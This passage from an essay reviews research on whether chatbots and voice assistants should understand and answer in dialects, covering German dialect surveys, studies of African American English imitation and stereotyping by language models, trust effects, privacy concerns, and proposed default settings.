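| | Understands dialect | Answers in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Some respondents worried that a system wouldn't get their own local dialect right. Most (59%) opposed dialect spellcheckers, and several said they didn't want software to replace their spellings with an arbitrary standard. Swiss respondents were keener than others on assistants that understand dialect (87%), and speakers of Low German, a declining regional language, were keener on chatbots that answer in it.

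The sample isn't representative, because the survey spread through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and 35% of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Excluding that 35% barely changed the ranking of the technologies. Respondents also rated whether a tool would be useful, but they might not use a tool they rated as useful.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans a similar question. For each of several situations, participants chose whether a system should always use standard English, always use AAE, detect and match the user's variety, or let the user switch. They could also say they had no preference as long as the system worked. Most chose either standard English or the option to switch. Standard English was the most popular choice for completing emails, while automatic matching was more acceptable for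 text messages.

People can easily support an option to switch because it doesn't commit them to using it. The survey suggests that many people want to choose for themselves, but it doesn't show how many would turn AAE on. Most participants had attended college, and their preferences may differ from those of people who find standard English harder to write.

AAE speakers who judged actual chatbot replies rated most of the AAE versions poorly. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), students who often use AAE rated conversations with chatbots that used no AAE, a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Twelve students rated written conversations and eight rated spoken ones. In writing, the standard English chatbot scored best on every quality, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting its role. In speech, the students preferred an African American voice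 reading standard English to a standard American voice reading the same words. The chatbot that used a lot of AAE scored worst in both writing and speech.

But the study was a poor test of matching. The students rated ready-made conversations that a language model had written. The user's side was in standard English, so the chatbots were using AAE with someone who hadn't. The heavy version also respelled words to show pronunciation, more than three times per turn. A chatbot that used a little AAE with someone who had used it first might have done better.

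Basoah and colleagues interviewed Black Americans who had seen ChatGPT continue their gossip in their own style. One gave it an "A for effort". Another found it "almost disrespectful" and compared its slang to that of films from the 1970s. She felt it was "making a lot of assumptions" about her, but she also thought AI should understand AAE and perhaps reply in it, if it could avoid stereotypes. Two others said conversing in AAE would make such tools more inclusive.

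### Imitation, trust and choice

Language models can exaggerate a dialect even when they imitate it well. Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans whether passages contained AAE features, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The raters didn't know whether each passage came from a person or a language model. Real interview speech averaged 0.18, and GPT-4o-mini's continuations of the same interviews averaged 1.18. Sandoval and colleagues take the ratings overall as a sign that models can write credible AAE, but GPT-4o-mini's higher score may mean that it overdid the dialect.

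On average, the raters disagreed that GPT-4o-mini's passages mocked Black speech (−0.57), but they disagreed more strongly about the real interviews (−0.88). Averages can also hide harmful passages. An older model, Mixtral, wrote "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up", and a rater strongly agreed that the passage was mocking. A user who gets one reply like that may not care that the others were fine. Newer models may write better AAE, but Fleisig and colleagues found that imitation increased stereotyping, which is a reason to test newer models before relying on their AAE.

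A familiar voice could also lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should. Finch and colleagues cite research in which people trusted professionals more when they shared characteristics such as ethnicity. In their own study, the chatbot was rated better at understanding the user when it had an African American voice, although the words were the same. With only eight raters, this is weak evidence, but it is worrying if the question is about medication and the system makes more mistakes in AAE.

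Automatic matching also raises a privacy problem, because the system has to identify a person's dialect, which often suggests their race, region or class. Painter and colleagues warn that people could misuse dialect-sensitive models to infer identity from text. If users chose the dialect in a setting, the system wouldn't have to infer it, but the company would still have to protect a stored preference for AAE as sensitive information.

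Always answering in standard English also has drawbacks. It implies that other dialects have no place in the conversation, and speakers who pick up a chatbot's wording may shift toward the standard. In the German survey, 31% said they would use their dialect more if suitable technology existed. Sandoval and colleagues believe that the benefits of offering AAE outweigh the risks. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, even if many don't want one.

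These concerns suggest that, by default, the system should understand every dialect it can, reply in standard English, and change how it writes only when the user asks. Autocomplete is a reasonable exception. It finishes the user's own sentence, so it should follow her dialect rather than attribute to her words she wouldn't use. The user's choice also has to be easy to reverse, and with Kou and colleagues' trained model it was not.

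But people rarely change default settings, so most replies would stay in standard English and AAE speakers might never learn that they had a choice. Developers could at least tell them that they can write in their own dialect. In a study by Park and colleagues, Korean students used Korean in more of their conversations when the chatbot presented itself as bilingual. A note beside the text box inviting people to write the way they talk might similarly encourage AAE speakers to use their dialect, provided the system can understand it.
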